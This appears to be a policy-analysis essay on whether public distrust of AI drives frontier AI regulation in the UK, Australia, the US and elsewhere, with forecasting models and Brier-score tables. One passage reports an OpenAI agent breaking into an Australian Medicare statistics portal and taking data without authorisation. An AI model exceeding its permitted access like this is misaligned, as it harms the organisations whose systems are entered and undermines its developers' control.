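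*Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that eighteen months later the government had not proposed a bill. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill" and said the government would look for particular areas that needed regulation. Labour had promised rules for only a handful of companies, so a narrow bill on frontier developers would still have fit her statement.

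The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay close to the Trump administration. They were also trying to attract AI companies to invest in data centres, which gave them another reason to wait. In June the paper reported that they now planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, said Britain would "test and understand" AI before regulating it. The government could already test new models through the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which it set up in 2023 and which relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

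Ministers could not use polling to justify the delay in regulating AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that favours stronger regulation, surveyed 1,928 British adults in late 2025. It found that 89% agreed that companies shouldn't roll out AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. Mandatory safety testing had 82% support, and only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries on AI if that meant lighter rules. The survey also found that 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's.

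Some of this support is probably weak. People tend to agree with statements that interviewers put to them, and it is hard to disagree that a product should be safe before anyone sells it. The survey also didn't measure how important the issue was to respondents. But even if we take 20 points off every figure, most people would still support mandatory testing.

Britain is the clearest case here of public distrust failing to make ministers act. The public wanted binding rules, the governing party had promised them, and its majority could have passed them. Ministers seem to have had no reason to fear the consequences of doing nothing, since voters disappointed by the lack of frontier AI legislation had no obvious party to switch to.

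### Australia before and after the Medicare breach

Australia's government considered an AI act for two and a half years before deciding not to pass one. It published a discussion paper in June 2023, and in September 2024 it proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. It offered three ways to make them law: adapting existing laws one by one, passing a framework law that would amend them, or passing a new AI act for the whole economy. Ed Husic, the minister behind the proposal, lost his cabinet post after the May 2025 election. That August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing work on the guardrails.

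On 2 December 2025 the government instead published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws, voluntary guidance and a new AI Safety Institute. Australians were among the most worried about AI in Pew's survey that year, but the government still dropped the guardrails.

The Australian government began to take a harder line in mid-2026. On 15 July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory rules requiring large data centres to put as much power into the grid as they used. He also set up an Office of AI, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) reports that the plan was meant to address concerns about copyright, education, work and energy. These were ordinary economic grievances, and the plan apparently had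 little to do with the safety of frontier models.

On 18 June, an AI agent developed by OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, and took information without authorisation. The government did not know about the breach at first. OpenAI says it learned of it in August, and it told the government in September. The company said the breach was unintentional and compromised no private information. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that at least four Australian government websites were involved, including this one.

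By 6 October the Australian government was consulting on mandatory standards for both data centres and frontier models, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). On 10 November Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that companies operating in Australia would have to keep security controls throughout a model's development, manage serious risks, and quickly tell the government about incidents such as a model acting against its developer's intentions.

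The regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties", including on companies that refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The AI Safety Institute would do the checks. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, including one to consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. By late November, none of this was law and the government hadn't said how large the penalties would be. AI-specific laws weren't due to start until 2027.

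The EU already requires developers of the riskiest models to test them and report serious incidents, although Albanese called Australia "the first mover in this space". The plan is a larger change for Australia itself, where within a year the government went from rejecting a general AI law to promising one of the stricter regimes for frontier developers.

The breach did little damage, and Albanese called its direct implications minor. It mattered politically because it was easy to understand and because people could blame a company, which had taken weeks to tell anyone. The state was also a victim, so ministers had their own reasons to be angry, whatever voters felt. We can't tell from one case how much ministers' anger and public feeling each contributed.

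A little evidence suggests that voters' concerns influenced the government's decision. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters that if the government expected a backlash from Washington, it had decided that "the local politics of people's concerns" favoured action. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) carries an AI-generated summary that lists public distrust among the problems ministers warned about. Fraser's comment is an outsider's guess about motives, and the summary is even weaker evidence. Polls from before and after the September disclosure would help more.

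Australia also had fewer reasons than most countries to regulate AI companies lightly. None of the leading developers is Australian, so the cost of strict rules would fall mostly on foreign firms, much as restrictions on GM crops cost European farmers little because they weren't growing them. OpenAI and Anthropic were partners in two planned data centres that still needed official approval, which gave them good reason not to quarrel with the government over incident reports.

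The government had also grown used to conflict with technology companies. It had banned children under 16 from social media the year before, over American objections, and had refused to let AI developers train on Australian work without paying for it. A government without that record might have responded to the same breach with only a warning letter.

### The United States federal government

American presidents have mostly dealt with frontier AI under laws meant for national defence and trade. The reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 order was based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for the country's defence. That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "insight forums" on AI. At the first, he asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and all the guests, including Sam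 Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, raised their hands. The plan his group published in May 2024 proposed at least $32 billion a year for AI research but no binding rules for frontier models.

Congress passed the Take It Down Act on intimate images in 2025, with a House vote of 409 to 2. So members can agree on AI when the harm is easy to picture and few organised interests object.

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New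 De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need permission in practice.

National security explains these actions better than public distrust does. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals, and the public has no part in the decision. Americans' concern about AI also stayed flat while federal policy went from removing reporting requirements to taking models off the market. The same administration was still trying to stop states from passing their own AI rules, which were much more popular.

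In early November, around election day, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A president who wanted credit from voters would presumably have told them what the government was testing for. This weakens the argument that the White House wanted to look tough on AI companies before the midterm elections, although polls gave it a reason to, since most Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

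If this reading is right, public distrust had little to do with one of the harshest actions any government has taken against a frontier developer. The nearest precedent is from Italy, where the data protection authority ordered OpenAI in March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data, citing privacy and the lack of age checks. ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. In both countries officials could act within days because they used existing powers, as the American nuclear regulator did after Three Mile Island.

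These powers are limited as safety regulation. Export controls can stop a company from offering a model to foreigners, but they don't set rules for testing the model or for responding when an agent escapes control. An administration can impose restrictions in June and lift them in July, and it can stop using them altogether without a vote in Congress.

Members of Congress had put forward three broader proposals by early December 2026, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

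| Proposal | Sponsor | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Has one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm their models do to third parties without being told to, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

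These proposals look more like a response to public distrust than the export controls do. Liability for what a model does unprompted would cover incidents like the Medicare breach, and leaving state laws alone would probably be popular. Still, none had become law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and a single Republican backer leaves it far short of the 60 votes a bill usually needs in the Senate.

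### Who answers when governments ask

Governments can also learn what people think by inviting them to write in. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three consultations on AI, looking at who responded, what the government did to reach people and whether officials showed that they had used the answers.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | Models whose weights anyone can download | Roadmap for ethical AI |
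| Open for comment | June to August 2023 | February to March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Submissions per million people | About 19 | About 1 | About 1.4 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published submissions) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (57.5%) |

Aaronson and Moreno report that less than 1% of the population took part in each of the consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States. The actual shares were far below 1%. Even in Australia, which had the highest rate of the three, about one person or organisation in 50,000 sent a submission. The American notice had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia released its draft two days before its consultation opened and published the final version six days after it closed, with much the same structure and content.

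The paper concludes that none of the three governments was really responsive. Australia did the most. It held 11 roundtables and an online town hall, published a summary of what people had said, and set up a temporary expert group, which operated until September 2024. The paper's conclusion may be a little harsh on Australia, since the government proposed mandatory guardrails that month, and many submissions had asked for such rules. But the government dropped the guardrails 15 months later, which supports the paper's conclusion.

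It isn't obvious that officials should follow consultations more closely, because most people who write in have a stake in the subject, and what they want can differ a lot from what the public wants. In the American consultation, the anonymous individuals strongly favoured open models. In July 2024 the agency that ran it recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them. This matched what many commenters wanted, but the agency's report didn't show whether the comments had influenced it. Following these comments would have meant regulating frontier AI less, however worried the general public was.

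The 2020 consultation on the European Commission's white paper, an early step towards the AI Act, drew 1,215 responses, fewer than three per million EU residents. About a third came from individuals. Of all respondents, 42% wanted a completely new law, 33% thought existing laws might need changes, and 3% thought existing laws were fully sufficient. The Commission proposed a new law, which it had probably intended to do regardless of the responses.

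Organised groups can use a consultation to put pressure on a government. When the British government asked about AI and copyright in the winter of 2024–25, it received more than 11,500 responses, or about 170 per million people, after musicians, writers and publishers had campaigned for months. Of those who used the online form, 88% wanted to require companies to get a licence in all cases, and only 3% backed the option ministers had said they preferred. Ministers have since backed away from that option. The respondents weren't a random sample of the public, but they had money at stake and the support of well-known people and newspapers. People who fear an accident with a frontier model have no comparable trade body.

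### Comparing the six cases

The concern column in the table below gives the share of adults who told Pew in 2025 that they were mainly concerned about AI. The salience column is a judgement based on the events above, because pollsters didn't ask about salience the same way everywhere.

| | Concern | Salience when the government decided | Trigger event | Industry position | Veto points | Result |
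|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 37% (average of nine members) | Low in 2021, higher after ChatGPT | None for the Act; Grok images for the 2026 ban | Wanted lighter and later rules | Many | Binding law, with high-risk rules delayed to 2027–28 |
| South Korea | 16% | Very low | None for the framework act | Wanted certainty and support | Few | Binding law, with fines deferred for at least a year |
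| Japan | 28% | Low | None | Preferred voluntary rules | Few | Promotion law without penalties |
| UK | 39% | Low | None | Ministers were seeking its investment | Few | No frontier bill by December 2025 |
| Australia | 49% | Low in 2025, high from September 2026 | Medicare breach | Foreign developers waiting for data-centre approvals | Some | Guardrails dropped, then mandatory standards announced |
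| US (federal) | 50% | Rising | AI incidents of 2026, for the bills in Congress | Divided, with most leading developers based there | Many | No frontier statute; voluntary testing and export controls |

Public concern about AI poorly predicts which countries passed laws. The two countries with the most worried publics had no frontier AI law by the end of 2026, while the country with the least worried public had one. The number of veto points is no better a predictor, because the EU passed its AI Act despite having many, and Britain's government did not pass a law despite its large majority. Veto points may still matter in the US, where the bills have not yet faced a vote.

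Industry could rarely stop a law altogether, but it strongly influenced when the rules would take effect and how much they demanded. This was true even in the EU, whose law was the strictest of the six. Japan dropped the penalties in its early draft from the final law. Companies had less success against rules such as those on fake sexual images, where the public could see a victim and few firms wanted to defend the product.

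The stage at which public distrust failed to lead to stricter regulation also varied by country. British ministers never introduced a bill on the issue. Members of the US Congress did, but no bill has passed. Japan's government responded to public anxiety with a law that restricts no one. The EU adopted binding rules and then postponed some of them, and South Korea postponed its fines.

The best evidence that distrust can matter comes from comparing Australia at two points in time. Australians were already very worried about AI in 2025, when their government dropped mandatory rules, and eleven months later the same prime minister promised stricter ones. The level of worry can't explain the change by itself. A small breach, a foreign company's late disclosure, and the fact that the government had already started to tighten its rules can explain it, though voters' existing distrust may well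 have made the promise easier to make.

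## Forecasting the politics of frontier AI

Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance that a country will pass a binding frontier safety law, with penalties for developers who break it, within two years. If a new poll shows that the country's public is much more worried about AI than most, the forecaster should, on the evidence so far, raise the estimate by about two or three percentage points.

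### How much to adjust for distrust

Hardly any country has passed such a law, so the starting estimate for a typical democracy should be low. Take 10% for illustration. The adjustment then depends on how closely public concern and lawmaking are correlated. If both follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution across countries, the chance for one country is

P(law) = 1 − Φ[(1.28 − r·z) / √(1 − r²)]

where r is the correlation, z is how many standard deviations the country's concern lies above the average, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. The 1.28 is the level that only 10% of countries exceed. In Pew's 2025 figures for the 16 countries compared earlier, a standard deviation is about 11 points, a little more than the gap between France and Canada.

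| Correlation between concern and law | Chance of a law if 25% are mainly concerned | Chance of a law if 46% are mainly concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.10 | 8% | 12% |
| 0.17 | 7% | 13% |
| 0.50 | 2% | 18% |

The correlation between concern and the number of AI laws in those countries was 0.10. A chain of five strong links from distrust to enforcement would produce a correlation of 0.17. The data are consistent with a correlation as high as about 0.50, but also with a negative one, which would mean that countries where people worry more tend to have fewer AI laws.

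Someone who starts from a prediction market's odds for the United States should probably not raise them because of public distrust, since the traders have already seen the polls.

### How past forecasts turned out

In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, a crowd of forecasters ended at a 1% chance of a binding federal AI law before 2026, and Congress passed none. On Manifold, where people bet play money, traders correctly expected a veto in *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* They did less well in *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*, which also showed the odds for New York. Another Manifold market, *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, listed several kinds of federal law, from limits on deepfakes to limits on large models.

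The table gives Brier scores for the forecasts whose outcomes we know. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Question | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding US federal AI law before 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | Last before closing | 1% | No | 0.00 |
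| Newsom signs SB 1047 (Manifold) | September 2024 | 17% | No | 0.03 |
| US law on pornographic deepfakes by January 2027 (Manifold) | April 2025 | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| California AI safety law in 2025 (Manifold) | June 2025 | 47% | Yes | 0.28 |
| New York AI safety law in 2025 (Manifold) | June 2025 | 24% | Yes | 0.58 |

The average score is 0.19, a little better than answering 50% every time. Even this overstates the forecasters' skill, because the 1% is the crowd's last figure before the question closed, and the Senate had already passed the deepfake bill when traders gave it 75%.

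Both large errors were forecasts about state laws, and both forecasts were too low. Traders may have expected the companies to stop the new bills as they had helped to stop SB 1047, and overlooked that a weaker bill is easier for a governor to sign. Because New York's final text followed California's, the two errors are closer to one mistake than to two separate ones.

Other forecasts are still open. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* showed odds of 9% on the betting site Polymarket in June 2026. On Metaculus, a site that pools volunteers' forecasts, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21% that July. The wording probably explains much of the gap, because Polymarket counts only bills that become law, while Metaculus also counts executive orders. By early December, Congress had passed nothing that would count, and the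 June executive order on model testing was voluntary.

Forecasts for later years disagree widely. Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025) listed a 25% chance that the US would make safety checks on AI models mandatory before 20 January 2029, down from 35% in August 2025. Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* listed 82% for testing requirements by 2028 and 49% for a licence to develop frontier models. Metaculus is the better starting point because few people had traded on the Manifold questions, and the word "implement" in them may be loose enough to cover voluntary tests.

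The most careful forecast concerns government action, with or without a new law. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. The median member of each group gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The directive didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released the models.

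Published predictions that Congress would do little have mostly been right. The consultancy Capstone (2025) thought it unlikely that Congress would pass AI legislation in 2026, including any law overriding the states. The law firm Fisher Phillips made a similar prediction in its *FP Forecast 2026*. Both predictions look correct with a few weeks of 2026 left, but they were easy to make because most bills fail.

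In Tech Policy Press' *Expert Predictions on What's at Stake in AI Policy in 2026*, Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI predicted that small states would hold back under federal pressure while California and New York pushed ahead. Ten fewer states had passed AI laws by July than a year earlier, which fits the prediction, but the year's boldest frontier AI law came from Illinois.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has graded its own predictions since 2018. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, and finds that the misses were more often wrong about timing than direction. It was better at predicting what AI companies would do within a year than what governments would. According to State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), a 2024 prediction that the EU would apply the AI Act more softly than people expected was graded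 only a partial hit in 2025. The EU delayed the Act's high-risk rules the following year.

### Four views of the politics ahead

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, written after Congress dropped a second attempt to override state AI laws in December 2025, argues that the politics are moving against the companies. Polls from autumn 2026 support this view. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat from AI to human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% held that view. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos finding that most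 voters want the government to write new rules.

The view depends on how much voters care about AI relative to other issues, which none of these polls measures. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities days before the election.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, agrees that AI will become unpopular but doubts that this will produce good or even predictable rules. *Seductive Salience* argues that politicians fit new issues into the fights they are already having. Bernie Sanders, for example, has long campaigned against corporate power and now campaigns for a pause in AI. The harms that voters notice may therefore have little to do with the harms that AI causes. Leicht expects the strength of anti-AI politics to depend on how easily people can connect older grievances to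 AI and how angry they are about them. He thinks voters will blame AI if unemployment rises for any reason, and he expects AI policy to be volatile when AI is a prominent political issue.

Leicht's best evidence is the fight over state laws, where Nashville musicians, child-safety campaigners and people afraid of human extinction could all oppose the same moratorium without agreeing on what should replace it. A coalition this broad can block a bill, but its members may split when they have to draft legislation together.

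Some evidence against the claim about unemployment is that American states passed fewer AI laws between 2018 and 2022 when unemployment and inflation rose. Chinnu Parinandi, who worked on the study that found this, suggested in an interview with Grossmann (*Making AI policy*, 2025) that lawmakers feared blame for policies that the public might connect with job losses. But many laws of that period promoted AI, so the same motive could lead legislators to attack AI companies now. A recession might therefore reduce AI promotion and increase AI restriction.

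Leicht wants experts and companies to settle frontier safety rules quietly, before the issue becomes a campaign theme. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on what companies will accept. SB 53 and the RAISE Act went through this kind of negotiation and came out workable but mild. Leicht argues that the threat of an angrier public later should make companies compromise now. If so, distrust could shape a law without voters ever raising the subject, and a researcher looking for a link between distrust and regulation would miss it.

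A more pessimistic view for supporters of regulation is that money and competition with China will hold rules back. Capstone expected the Trump administration to focus on building up the AI industry and buying from it. The White House justified its order against state AI laws partly by describing a race with foreign adversaries. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, report that almost all the foreign policy experts they surveyed thought governments were failing to keep pace with AI, and that AI labs were gaining power relative to the public sector.

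But AI companies don't all want the same thing. In October 2026 Anthropic was privately circulating a bill on Capitol Hill that would let the government block a model only if it risked more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic pitches Congress on when Washington could block a frontier AI model* (2026), which relays a Politico report. This suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect to stop all legislation. Competition with China can also justify controls, as the June order to Anthropic showed.

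That order is the best evidence for the view that governments will act for security reasons whatever the public thinks. Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* notes that new federal legislation may be years away, so near-term oversight has to rely on existing powers, which it doubts are enough for anything like a full licensing system. Governments could also take part in building AI. For *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney ran a workshop on this possibility with six professional forecasters and five policy experts, who looked at how governments had handled comparable technologies before giving their estimates.

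These views are partly about different outcomes, so they conflict less than they seem to. The security view is strongest as an explanation of sudden orders to particular companies. Industry pressure best explains why a federal statute is unlikely in an ordinary year. Leicht's argument applies to the content of any statute Congress passes in an unusual year.

### A forecast with and without a trigger event

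Since accidents can change the politics so much, it helps to split the forecast in two:

P(law) = P(T) × P(law | T) + [1 − P(T)] × P(law | no T)

T is a trigger event, here an AI incident that stays in the national news for weeks and can be blamed on a company. P(law | T) is the chance that a law passes if T happens. The inputs below are illustrative judgements for a typical democracy over two years, and nobody has measured them.

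The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a rough lower limit for P(T). The median expert saw a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, or roughly 7% over two years. A trigger event can be far less harmful. The Medicare breach did minor damage and still changed Australian policy, so 30% seems reasonable for P(T).

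Suppose also that the chance of a law is 20% after a trigger event and 6% without one. The forecast is then

0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.06 = 10.2%

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Central value | Low value and forecast | High value and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a trigger event | 30% | 10%, giving 7.4% | 60%, giving 14.4% |
| Chance of a law after one | 20% | 5%, giving 5.7% | 50%, giving 19.2% |
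| Chance of a law without one | 6% | 2%, giving 7.4% | 15%, giving 16.5% |

The chance of a law after a trigger event affects the forecast most, mainly because it is the hardest to estimate and so has the widest range. Governments reacted very differently to Fukushima, and after Three Mile Island the American regulator tightened its rules largely without new legislation. But a ten-point error in the chance of a law without a trigger event would move the forecast by seven points, compared with three for the same error in the chance after an event, because most two-year periods don't contain a trigger event.

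The possibility of a major disaster adds little to a two-year forecast of whether a law will pass. Although such a disaster would make a law much more likely, it is unlikely to happen in that time. With a 7% chance of an event as large as the one the panel considered, and a 60% chance of a law after it, the overall chance of a law is 9.8%.

Distrust could enter this calculation in two ways. It could raise the odds of a law a little whether or not there is an accident, in which case a public one standard deviation more worried than average raises the forecast from about 10% to 13%, as before. Or it could matter only after an accident. If it raises the chance of a law after an accident from 20% to 35%, the forecast rises to 14.7%, but its effect would be very hard to see before an accident happened.

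Australia looks more like the second case, but one country isn't enough to establish a rule. If the second case is the general pattern, a forecaster should make a small adjustment for distrust in quiet times and a larger one in the weeks after an incident.

### What to watch

The most useful poll for forecasting AI politics is Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, in which Americans name the country's most important problem in their own words each month. A rise in the share who name AI would be better evidence of political pressure than another ten-point rise in concern on a poll about AI, because nobody has prompted them. The petition experiment suggests why this matters, since many more people wanted politicians to act than signed a petition. If the share does rise, people's reasons for naming AI will also matter, because anger about jobs or electricity bills may not help a frontier safety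 law pass.

Party positions matter more in the United States than in most countries because a bill usually needs support from both parties in the Senate. If one party made AI safety its own cause, the issue would get more attention but could lose the other party's votes. A second or third Republican backer for one of the draft bills would be a better sign of progress than many Democratic ones. In Britain, a single opposition party could worry ministers by taking up frontier AI.

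After an incident, forecasters can look at whether one company is clearly to blame, whether it hid the problem, and whether the government was a victim. All three applied to the Medicare breach, if taking weeks to disclose it, as OpenAI did, counts as hiding it. A diffuse harm, such as a slow rise in fraud, could cost far more money but leave legislators with no company to summon to a hearing.

Drafted bills affect how much a government can do with the attention it gets. In an August article, a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, which advocates AI safety legislation, listed the FRONTIER Act, the AI Risk Evaluation Act and the fight over state laws as things to follow (Fortune, 2026). Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported in mid-September that the chance to pass anything before the midterms was essentially gone, although a few senators were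 still trying. If an incident happens in the next Congress, members will have texts ready, but without one, those texts may only lead to better hearings.

Attempts to override state AI laws are also worth following. In March 2026, traders in Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* gave a 24% chance that Congress would pass a law overriding at least some of them. Companies want an override more than any other concession, so progress on it may be an early sign of a federal deal that includes some safety duties.

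### Faster AI and slow legislatures

AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and AI experts thought AI was unlikely to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The panel that estimated 2030 for restricted releases is made up of the same kinds of people. If they also predicted too late a date for the capabilities that would alarm a government, the 2030 estimate should be earlier. Some panel members already saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and pointed to the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2026. Others thought voluntary restraint by companies would make state action unnecessary.

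New laws won't speed up as much as AI progress does. If faster progress doubles the rate of trigger events, the chance of at least one in two years rises from 30% to 51%, but the forecast for a law rises only from 10.2% to 13.1%. Legislatures also work slowly, as the history of the AI Act shows. Several of the State of AI Report's missed predictions came true later, which also suggests caution. Forecasters who have underestimated the pace of AI and overestimated the pace of governments should expect more emergency orders under existing powers but few extra statutes.

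Statutes also become outdated quickly because AI develops so fast. A threshold based on computing power may cover the right models when a law passes but the wrong ones by the time it takes effect. Legislators can let a regulator update the threshold, but then the law's effect depends more on the regulator.

### Passing is not the same as binding

A forecasting question about whether a law "passes" can resolve as yes even if little changes for AI companies. The RAND Forecasting Initiative partly avoided this by requiring binding provisions, such as mandatory standards, prohibited uses or compliance rules that an authority can enforce. Funding for research, a committee to study AI or a new definition of AI didn't count. Executive orders didn't count either, so the June action against Anthropic wouldn't have counted.

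Even binding legal text can be hard to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework for leaving "severe risk" undefined, although its parts on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depended on the term. Under the proposal, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop the missing tests later, with the companies it would be testing. The institute worried more that Congress could override state laws at once while the federal system took years to build, leaving a period with neither. A forecaster could then correctly predict that a frontier AI law would pass in a year when the rules on developers became looser.

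Thresholds can have the same effect. A law that let the government block a model only for harm above $1 billion or 50 casualties would probably not have applied to the Medicare breach.

Forecasting whether a law will bind developers therefore takes more steps. To use illustrative numbers again, if a law has a 10% chance of passing, then a 50% chance of taking effect without a long delay or serious weakening, and then a 50% chance that the regulator uses it against a developer within three years, the chance of all three is 2.5%. The 50% chance of delay or weakening is not especially pessimistic, given that legislators replaced Colorado's AI act before it started, the EU postponed its high-risk rules and South Korea deferred its fines.

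Public distrust probably helps less with these later steps, since few people follow a regulator's technical standards. There are also fewer forecasts about these steps. One exception is Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025), which asked whether a court would stop California from enforcing any part of its frontier AI law. Forecasting questions about whether a regulator will fine a frontier developer, or order it to change a model, by a given date would cover the other steps.
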